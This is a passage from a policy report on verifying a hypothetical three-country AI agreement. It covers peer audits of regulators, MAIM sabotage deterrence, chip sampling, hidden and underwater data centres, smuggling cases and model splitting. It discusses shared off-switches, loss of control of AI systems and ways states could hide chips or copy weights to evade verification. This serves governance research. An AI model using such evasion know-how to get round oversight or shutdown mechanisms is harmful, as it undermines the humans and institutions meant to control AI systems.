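| US Diffusion Rule (rescinded November 2026) | Yes, both chips and weights | No |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | Partly, through licences for some destinations and limits on who uses the chips | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only if the developer's own framework does | Only if the developer's own framework does |
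| EU AI Act | No | Partly: the Commission can order a model off the EU market |
| White House accord | Not among its reported commitments | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No specific promise | No specific promise |

The only arrangement that capped companies' shares of computing power by location never took effect, and no arrangement gives several governments shared power to halt an AI system. National regulators have the legal tools to check a location cap, but no legislature has yet told them to do so.

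### Governments that audit each other's regulators

B and C also need a reason to believe A's regulator. Governments already audit one another's regulators in banking and aviation, where a weak regulator in one country can endanger people in others.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In a mutual evaluation, a team of mostly officials from other governments, such as prosecutors and bank supervisors, studies a country's laws and then visits for about two weeks. The team grades the country on whether its laws meet 40 recommendations and, using 11 outcomes, on whether they work in practice. The member governments discuss the report before the Task Force publishes it.

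A country that does badly usually gets time to improve. If it doesn't, the Task Force may put it on the grey list, a public list of countries under increased monitoring, and agree a plan of reforms with it. The Task Force puts the worst cases on a blacklist and asks its members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to business with them. Dealing with foreign banks then becomes slower and more expensive, which hurts the country without anyone having to send troops or inspectors.

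Both the United States and China have accepted this kind of review. The 2016 report on the United States and the 2019 report on China both criticised the country for failing to ensure that authorities could find out who really owned companies. A verifier of AI chips would need the same information to work out whose share a rented data hall counts towards.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its teams include its own staff and experts lent by member states. They examine whether each authority has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors, and a working system for licensing airlines and correcting faults, but they do not inspect the airlines themselves. The organisation publishes a percentage score for each country and adds a public warning if it finds a significant safety concern that the country fails to fix promptly.

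The organisation cannot ground an airline, but other governments can refuse to let its planes land. After auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's licensing of airlines in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand had to recertify its airlines, and the organisation lifted its warning in October 2017.

A similar audit of A's chip regulator could take B's and C's officials two weeks a year. They would ask whether the regulator can enter any data centre without notice, how often it did so last year, and what happened when its count differed from the company's. They could then choose three of A's eight listed sites and watch the regulator's staff recount the chips. If A had falsified the count at one site, they would have a three-in-eight chance of picking it, but they would not find a ninth site that A had left off the list.

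The audit should look most closely at how rules are enforced in practice. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the American code still limited where companies could put their computing power, but BIS had announced in a press release that it was no longer enforcing those limits. The Task Force grades results separately to catch this kind of gap, but its evaluations are years apart, and a regulator can change its enforcement in an afternoon. A, B and C would need to require notice of any such change and a new audit soon afterwards.

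### Capture and auditors' fees

Regulators may come to serve the companies they regulate. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to embarrass it, and a government with one leading company may not want to embarrass it either. Foreign auditors reduce this problem, because B's officials have no prospect of a job at A's company and would be happy to find its mistakes. But A can then question B's motives and say that B exaggerated. Including officials from countries outside the agreement would make that harder to claim.

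Politicians can also capture a regulator. BIS described the November 2026 rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue it. Other departments that can write a regulator's rules can probably also tell it what not to inspect. Peer audits would make such interference more awkward for A but could not prevent it.

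Private auditors have a simpler conflict of interest. Illinois requires the developer to hire its own auditor, and a firm that reports too many problems may not be hired again. A, B and C could remove most of the incentive to underreport by having the operator pay into a common fund. The three regulators would jointly appoint the auditor and pay it a fixed fee from that fund. No auditor would serve more than a few years in a row. A second firm would recount a random sample of racks, and any auditor whose figures proved false would lose its licence.

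Licensing alone would be weaker protection. The American security assessors can lose their licences, but under the Diffusion Rule the company they were assessing would still have been their client. The three governments should also agree that each can veto or dismiss an auditor, because a firm based in A may depend on A's government for other work, and A's courts could order it to withhold its findings from B and C.

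## The case against relying on verification

One country's officials could audit a rival's chip regulator every year and still learn nothing about a data centre that the rival's army had built in secret. Some sceptics expect rivals to cheat in this way undetected, so they would refuse the treaty altogether. Others think the checks could work but would expose too many secrets or take away too much independence, and they might accept less intrusive ones. Still others worry that an organisation able to find and halt every advanced AI system would itself be dangerous, so they would want strict limits on its powers.

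### Cheating and getting away with it

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because American law would enforce it, and the Chinese Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies do not. They add that China is behind in advanced models and hardware, so a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up.

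They also argue that AI gives inspectors nothing useful to count. One model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without anything changing in the building. According to a note in the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and the authors then edited it.

This objection is strong against a treaty on what AI systems may do, but much weaker against a location cap, because a chip in A counts towards A's share whatever it is computing. Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy also depends on tracking hardware. They want the United States and its allies to deny advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including chips already sold and chips rented through the cloud. They admit that some chips get past current controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over the destination of servers containing Nvidia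 chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If nobody can find out where chips go, export controls will fail for the same reason as a treaty.

The evidence that China intends to cheat is indirect. Dodge and Hochberg rely on China's record in trade agreements and on other countries' violations of arms treaties. Better inspections would not have helped with one of their examples, Germany's rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, because, as they acknowledge, the other governments knew about it and lacked the will to respond.

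The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better example of cheating that outsiders missed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret work, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments were suspicious but began to grasp the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

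A, B and C should take this case seriously, because a secret data centre could pass for an ordinary one, as the Soviet laboratories passed for civilian institutes. But the case shows what a state may do when nobody has the right to inspect it. Because the convention had no inspectors, it is weak evidence about how well inspections work. American and British experts visited several of the institutes in January 1991, and although their hosts concealed a good deal, they left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official at Biopreparat, had assumed that the Americans had one too, but he later said that a tour of American sites that December persuaded him otherwise.

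Sceptics can accept all this and still argue that the stakes make cheating rational. If A gains 100 from hiding 60,000 chips undetected and loses 50 if detected, it gains on average by cheating unless the chance of detection is above two thirds. If the hidden chips might let A dominate its rivals, and are worth 1,000, the chance has to be above 95 per cent. Detection must also come early enough for B and C to remove A's advantage.

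One reply is that the prize is smaller than it looks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a small lead in AI would probably not bring dominance, because rivals could steal the leader's weights or sabotage its data centres, and the leader might lose control of its own system. The paper gives each outcome an illustrative value for a state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
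| State races | 3 | 1 |

On these figures, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it does better by racing if its rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival's restraint therefore still has reason to race, although the paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does.

A penalty that reduced the value of racing alone from 3 to 2 would change this. Restraint would then be the better choice for any state that thought its rival was more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. Verification would help the state estimate that likelihood, but someone would still have to impose the penalty. *Against racing to AGI* finds few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to influence major powers.

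The difference between open and closed countries may even give Americans a reason to want inspections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes security at American AI companies as shockingly lax and says that Chinese companies are probably much harder to infiltrate. If so, Beijing already learns more about American AI than Washington learns about Chinese AI, and inspections on equal terms would give Washington more new information than Beijing. This argument for inspections depends on whether outsiders can find undeclared chips in a closed country and whether its government would let inspectors in.

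### What the checks would give away

Even if inspectors could find every hidden chip, A might refuse to admit them because of what else they would learn. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that human inspectors could pick up or leak sensitive information. An engineer from B who examined A's software to check a rule about training might learn a useful algorithm, and no treaty could undo that.

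A register of chips could also serve as a list of targets. If A gives B the addresses of its eight sites, B knows where to aim in a war. The added risk is probably small for the biggest data centres, which satellites can see anyway, and larger for small or military sites.

Sharing the AI system itself would give away more. Dodge and Hochberg point to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under what became the IAEA. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Engineers from A, B and C who ran a joint system would likewise take home skills their governments could use elsewhere.

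The best answer to the secrecy objection is to ask for less information. B can verify a location cap without knowing what A's chips compute, and most of the equipment designed for more intrusive checks would release only a fixed result. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect data centres and report only whether they comply. But A and B would both have to trust the AI inspector, and AI Frontiers says such tools do not yet exist. Network taps and isolated computers may be ready sooner, but nobody has shown that they can both keep secrets from a hostile state and catch it cheating.

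Countries that buy chips also have reason to object, because foreigners who can switch off the chips behind a country's banks and hospitals have power over that country. Anthropic's customers abroad experienced a limited form of this when the American order of June 2026 temporarily cut off their access to two models.

Most countries already depend on foreign suppliers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 30 countries hosted public cloud services with AI chips. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 cloud regions (groups of data centres) that offered them. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes mainly about limits on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He argues that if governments restrict access without providing a supervised alternative, users will turn to unauthorised tools, smugglers and suppliers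 outside Western rules. He cites one network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

An off-switch could have the same effect. Buyers afraid of it would look for chips without one, and every such sale would leave more of the world's computing power outside the agreement. There is little evidence on how many buyers would do this. The number would depend partly on the price and quality of the alternatives, which are improving as China makes more of its own chips.

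Gomes does not oppose verification. He would keep models widely available, build safeguards into the chips, and create an international institution with some of the IAEA's functions. A joint switch might leave buyers less exposed than they are now. If A can cut off B today with a single order, B would be safer under a rule requiring two of the three parties to agree. The rule would protect B only if neither A nor the chipmaker kept a private way to bypass it, and engineers would have to demonstrate that no such bypass existed. It would not protect a country outside the agreement that buys the same chips but has no vote.

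### An organisation that can stop everything

A global verifier with the power to halt AI would know where every large group of chips was and could decide which of them ran. Whoever took control of it could stop everyone else's systems and leave their own running. A majority might be able to do this without breaking the rules, by declaring a rival's data centre dangerous or by extending a temporary halt for years. In the A-B-C agreement, B and C have enough votes to order a halt without A, and could threaten to do so to win a trade dispute.

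Even supporters of a global halt accept that it risks lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. The paper compares four approaches and rates the danger of lock-in as medium for its own plan, light regulation and mutual threats of sabotage, and as high for an American national project to control AI development.

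These ratings support the modest reply that refusing to build a shared off-switch would not remove the danger of concentrated power, because one government might instead end up controlling the strongest AI alone. But the ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, and both work at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt.

The parties could also limit the verifier's power. One organisation could keep the register while the parties held the keys needed for a halt, and every halt could expire after 30 days unless the parties voted to renew it. They could require any halt to stop all 300,000 chips at once, so that B and C could not shut A down without losing the system themselves. That rule would protect A only if B and C had no hidden halls and A could confirm that their chips had stopped.

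### Deterrence by sabotage

Sceptics who reject a treaty still need a way to restrain a rival. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips and develop AI as quickly as possible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such a race would end in sabotage or war, and propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

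MAIM starts from the assumption that no major power would sit still while a rival built superintelligence alone. The rival might use the system to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. The deterrence would work in four steps:

1. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects, largely through espionage.
2. If a rival seems to be making a bid for dominance, the state covertly sabotages the project, for example by corrupting a training run.
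3. If the rival carries on, the state moves up an escalation ladder to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.
4. Because each state expects this response, it does not make the bid.

The clearest example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares the response to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. This kind of attack comes before the rival has the weapon, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after a rival attacks.

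If country B's spies found a data hall that country A had hidden, B could cut the hall's power immediately, without having to expose an informer, persuade country C or wait for a council to vote. But nobody would check B's evidence before B acted.

MAIM can also include verification. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, and they favour jointly controlled off-switches. Hendrycks and Khoja say the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They doubt that rivals will rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, which they expect deterrence to provide.

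### Whether the threat would hold

Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that this reasoning is circular. B must be able to detect that A has crossed a line before it can credibly threaten to respond, but the threat is supposed to get B the access it needs to detect this. He suggests that B could avoid this problem only by threatening something it can already find, such as A's ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI. That would be much closer to blackmail, and A would have good reason to resist.

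Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In simulation exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going. A delay may not deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

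Poor information could make the threat dangerous as well as weak. AI Frontiers gives an example in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. A country could also miss a rival's real advance, because a better algorithm does not show up in satellite images. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had reportedly needed far less computing power than its American rivals. If each side fears missing a breakthrough and expects the other to strike first, both have a reason to attack early.

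Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond, and they argue that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. This is a good argument for preferring MAIM to an unrestrained race, but it does not show that MAIM would be safer than a verified agreement.

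Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage delays a project regardless of who carried it out.

Better security creates a harder problem for MAIM. Barnett and Scher explain that AI projects would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but little enough that rival governments could still watch and sabotage the projects. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if defences improved too much, missiles might be the only threat left. A, B and C would face this conflict because their joint system needs the strongest possible protection for its weights and keys, which would also make it harder for B to sabotage a secret copy in A.

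MAIM may also stop working as technology improves. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better chips and distributed training will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving a saboteur without obvious targets. The same change would make chip numbers harder to verify.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM would restrain the United States. He multiplies three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that, if so, Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The figures are rough personal judgments, and the order of events is only one of several possible.

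Researchers at RAND have proposed less aggressive alternatives. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict and protect American progress from disruption. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. With mutual restraint, each side would again need a way to know that the other was holding back.

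Delaney thinks even a successful MAIM standoff would last only with good verification, because a state that could not confirm its rival's compliance would be tempted to break out first. Abecassis would draw the red lines earlier, around chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, because they are easier to monitor than AI research. A state would then need to know how many chips its rival had, and where, even if it planned to rely on sabotage instead of inspectors.

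## Can anyone establish where the components are?

A government that wants to sabotage a rival's data centres has to find them first, and so does an inspectorate that wants to count the chips inside. Their chances depend mostly on what they are looking for. Inspectors can compare A's list of declared chips with the chips on site. Chips that A has left off the list are far harder to find, and nobody has a reliable way to establish where all the copies of a model's weights are.

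### Declared chips

A's declaration lists 120,000 chips by serial number, building and rack. The simplest method of verification, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is for each country to register its chips and for inspectors to visit the sites and look for a random sample of them. This needs no new technology, but the host has to let the inspectors in.

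Suppose 1 per cent of A's entries are false, meaning the chip is not at its listed location. The calculation is the same as for finding altered circuits in a batch of chips. Each random check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a true entry, so 300 checks find at least one false entry with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. This probability depends heavily on the share of false entries but hardly at all on the length of the list, so 300 checks would work about as well on a million chips.

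| False entries in A's list | Chips affected | Random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 12,000 | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 6,000 | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 1,200 | about 300 |
| 0.1 per cent | 120 | about 3,000 |

Inspectors have to spread their checks across many servers, because AI chips often come eight to a server and a cheat would probably remove whole servers. If they opened 38 servers and checked all 304 chips inside, they would have only a 32 per cent chance of finding a gap, because this amounts to only 38 checks. They need to open 300 servers, but can then check just one chip in each. If a pair of inspectors needs 20 minutes per server, five pairs could finish in about three days.

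Sampling from the list finds missing chips, including any that B and C declared but never had, but it does not find chips that are not on the list. If a hall listed at 20,000 chips contains 35,000, every listed chip will be in its place. Inspectors also have to pick racks at random on the floor and look up their serial numbers in the list. If the extra chips in that hall fill racks of their own, checking six random racks gives about a 97 per cent chance of finding some of them.

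A serial number on a casing is weak evidence of a working chip inside. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), a company in South-East Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went to China. When Super Micro's compliance staff planned an inspection, the conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. They allegedly prepared the replicas again for US Commerce Department officials.

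One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment says he lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were already in China. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* reports that smugglers in another case replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". Conversely, A could put genuine labels on replicas.

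Inspectors can detect replicas by giving each sampled chip a task that only a working chip can do. They could disconnect the server from the network, have the chip sign a random number with its built-in key, as in location attestation, and then time it on a long calculation. The signature identifies the chip, and the timing shows that A has not moved the key to cheaper hardware.

Inspectors from outside A would best verify declared chips, choosing the servers themselves and bringing their own test. Whether they come from B, C or an inspectorate makes little technical difference. A's regulator could do the same work, but B and C could not tell whether its staff had looked at replicas. A trial would settle most of the remaining doubt. The operator of one commercial data centre could hide a few dozen replicas and false serial numbers among several thousand servers, and inspectors could try to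 find them without knowing how many there were.

Sampling is good enough for a location cap but not for a joint shutdown, after which 16 missing chips could keep a slow copy of the system running. Sixteen chips take up only two of A's 15,000 servers. Inspectors would have to open about 11,600 servers to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that at least one of the two was missing, so they might as well check them all.

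### Undeclared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, divides the verifier's job into four subgoals:

- confirm that each party really did the computing work it declared
- confirm that this work complies with the rules
- confirm that the declared chips did no other large-scale work
- confirm that there are no undeclared clusters, either inside known data centres or at sites of their own.

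A party that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations of the first three kinds but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters, a party that plans carefully has only about a 20 per cent chance of being caught. The search for undeclared clusters is the most important check for a location cap.

The paper proposes six layers of verification, each largely independent of the others.

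| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a party may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar measurements, to check that the declared work adds up | Analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
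| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Outsiders find the results hard to confirm |

Any one of these layers could verify compliance on its own if the parties built it fully, but the paper expects determined states to get round the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Those three also do little to expose a secret hall, because it has no taps or sensors and A can keep older chips offline. Finding chips that A has already hidden therefore depends mainly on leaks and spying. A hall of 60,000 chips needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might tell somebody. But the Soviet biological weapons programme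 stayed largely hidden for years despite having tens of thousands of staff.

### Following chips or searching for buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, mainly because a state can probably hide small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters could together train a model that would otherwise need one site of 100,000 chips. Even if splitting the work made it 30 per cent more expensive, a state could afford it.

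Searching for data centres would also disturb many people who have no AI chips. More than 80 per cent of the power data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, and some of them house governments' classified networks. Chip production is much easier to watch, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

According to the report, though, a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. A's hidden hall, with 60,000, is just above that size. If A split it into 12 halls of 5,000 chips, each would be far below it.

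*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) looks more closely at how detection fails as sites get smaller. It cites a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones.

Cooling equipment probably explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100s has rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. The chillers for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

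Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts is unusual, but cryptocurrency mines also draw that much, and American officials have counted 137 of these mines in the United States alone. A load of 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 chips, looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses.

Four missed sites are weak evidence about small data centres, and intelligence agencies may do better than a program that uses public images. But nobody had disguised these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s in a state that is trying to hide them, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

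### The seabed, and easier places

A might also try to hide chips underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts and occupy 1.7 to 9 hectares.

Once the pods were running, outsiders would struggle to find them. At a depth of 35 metres, currents would normally spread the waste heat so widely that the surface warmed by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. The transformers would make the same 100 or 120 hertz hum as ships, wind farms and pumping stations. An underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect it, which would usually put the microphone inside the host's territorial waters.

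Building the cluster would be much harder to conceal. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables such a cluster needs. Satellites can track those ships and photograph the yards that make the pods.

Maintenance would also be difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. On land, a technician can clean or replace a faulty connection, but with current designs someone has to raise the whole pod. A could avoid some of this trouble by using the pods only to run a finished model, since groups of chips can then work separately and a fault in one group doesn't have to stop the others.

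Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Lorries could deliver the chips there with other goods, and nobody would notice staff coming and going. The difficulty of building underwater therefore does little to help B and C.

### How many chips are missing

Another way to judge how much A could hide is to compare the number of chips that exist with the number people can account for. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Of 20.2 million advanced chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for just 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites.

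Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It is more than three times the size of the entire A-B-C system, so public data cannot rule out a hidden hall of 60,000 chips.

The figures also contain errors of about the same size. In April, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the world total, that it had mistakenly counted among chips with no named owner (*Changelog*, 2026). One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.

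Smuggling is the best evidence of how many chips can get past a government that is trying to control them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. Court cases and investigative journalism account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents, about as many chips as A, B and C have declared together.

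Earlier evidence was much patchier. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS thought the data were probably unreliable.

Trade records now support the higher figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An inspectorate could make the same comparison for A, as the IAEA compares a state's reports with outside information. A would find this hard to prevent because its trading partners keep their own records, but a gap in trade figures would not show where the servers went.

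Even estimates of a whole country's computing power differ by hundreds of thousands of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the work that Chinese AI developers and users need done. A colleague who counted chips got 2.7 million. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies a total nearer 2 million. ChinaTalk includes Western chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a gap of 700,000 chips is more than 11 times what A's hidden hall would hold.

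Prosecutors usually catch smugglers long after the chips have gone. In October 2026, American police arrested the owner of a Californian company over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Taiwan had indicted nine people in another case the month before. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes charges brought in November 2025 against four people who had allegedly used a front company, Janford Realtor, since 2023.

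The penalties for smuggling chips may not deter many people. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) describes a sentence of one year and one day. Nvidia told reporters in 2025 that smuggled chips are a poor basis for a data centre because it will not repair or support them, but buyers evidently think they can run them without that help.

These cases are an imperfect guide to what A could do. Smugglers have to hide from the government that controls the exports, while A's government would help hide the hall. A could also buy 60,000 chips legally before the treaty took effect and leave them off its list, so the smuggling figures probably understate the problem. But they may overstate how many chips A could add later, because under a treaty inspectors would follow chips from the factory to the data centre, and none do now.

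Tracking new chips would at least make old hidden ones matter less. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. If the joint system grew at that rate, it would have 1.2 million declared chips after 18 months. A's 60,000 hidden chips would then raise its true share from 40 per cent to about 43, instead of 50. But the hidden chips could still run a copy of the system after a halt.

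No single verifier is good at finding undeclared chips. An inspectorate is best placed to watch the factories, particularly in Taiwan, and rivals' intelligence agencies to look for sites that already exist. A's regulator has the building permits and electricity records, but it wouldn't help if A's government had ordered the data hall built. The sceptics are probably right that a determined state could hide several thousand chips today, and it might manage tens of thousands.

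A government could test how large a secret site must be for intelligence agencies to find it. It could set up sites with the power use and cooling equipment of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 chips, using electric heaters in place of the chips, and give its allies' agencies a year to find them. The agencies would also learn whether satellites or informers find more sites.

### Weights and the missing gap

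Counting the chips in B would show that 1,000 were gone, but it would not show that someone had copied the weights, because copying leaves the original file unchanged. B can prove that it has the weights by answering questions about random parts of the file, but it cannot prove that it has no second copy. If B deletes a copy in front of inspectors, they learn that there is one fewer, but not whether any others remain.

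The parties therefore have to stop the copying as it happens or make the copies useless. To stop the copying, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping the weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitoring that data centre closely. It also suggests limiting the bandwidth of each group of, for example, 128 chips, so that the group could send out text but could not join a training run elsewhere. Like the connection limits in the Diffusion Rule, these bandwidth limits would slow an outside thief but would not stop A itself from copying the weights.

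### Splitting a model between parties

Dividing the model between parties would prevent any one of them from using or training it alone. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), mostly at the AI company DeepMind, tested how much protection this gives in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*. They imagined two parties who each hold some of the model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes data. One party runs the first layer and sends the result to the other, which runs the rest.

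The team wanted an alternative to cryptographic methods of sharing a model, which were far too slow for training large ones. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on numbers it cannot read, required more than 1,000 times the computing resources for each multiplication. Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate jointly without revealing their shares, required more than 24 times the resources. Splitting the model adds little computation, but it protects the model only if it would be expensive for a party to rebuild the layers it lacks.

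The researchers measured that expense by training a model, replacing one layer with random numbers and retraining it until it performed as well as before. They assumed that the attacker had every other layer and all the original training data. Their measure of difficulty was the cost of retraining by the fastest method available, divided by the cost of the original training. A value of 0 would mean that splitting the model gave no protection, and a value of 1 would mean that retraining cost the attacker as much as training the whole model from scratch.

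Two image-recognition models, AlexNet and ResNet50, needed about 40 per cent of the original training to recover fully. Partial recovery often took much less training. Models that learned to play video games were harder to restore, because a damaged model plays badly and so produces poor examples to learn from. One of them recovered much more easily when the attacker had a record of its earlier games. The difficulty of recovery depended on the missing layer's type and position, and very little on its number of weights.

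If the same 40 per cent figure applied to the joint system, splitting it would delay A but not stop it. Suppose the original training used 100,000 chips for 100 days. A's 60,000 hidden chips would need about 67 days to do 40 per cent of that work.

The real figure could be higher or lower. The researchers removed only one layer at a time, so a party missing a third of the model might have more to rebuild. But they tried only a few retraining methods and expected faster ones to exist. The image models were also thousands of times smaller than a model with a trillion weights.

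Later proposals, such as Forethought's design and flexHEGs, rely more on encryption. Even if the split were perfect, A could still get around it by distillation. A would question the joint system as an ordinary user and train its own smaller model on the answers.

### Training across borders, and published weights

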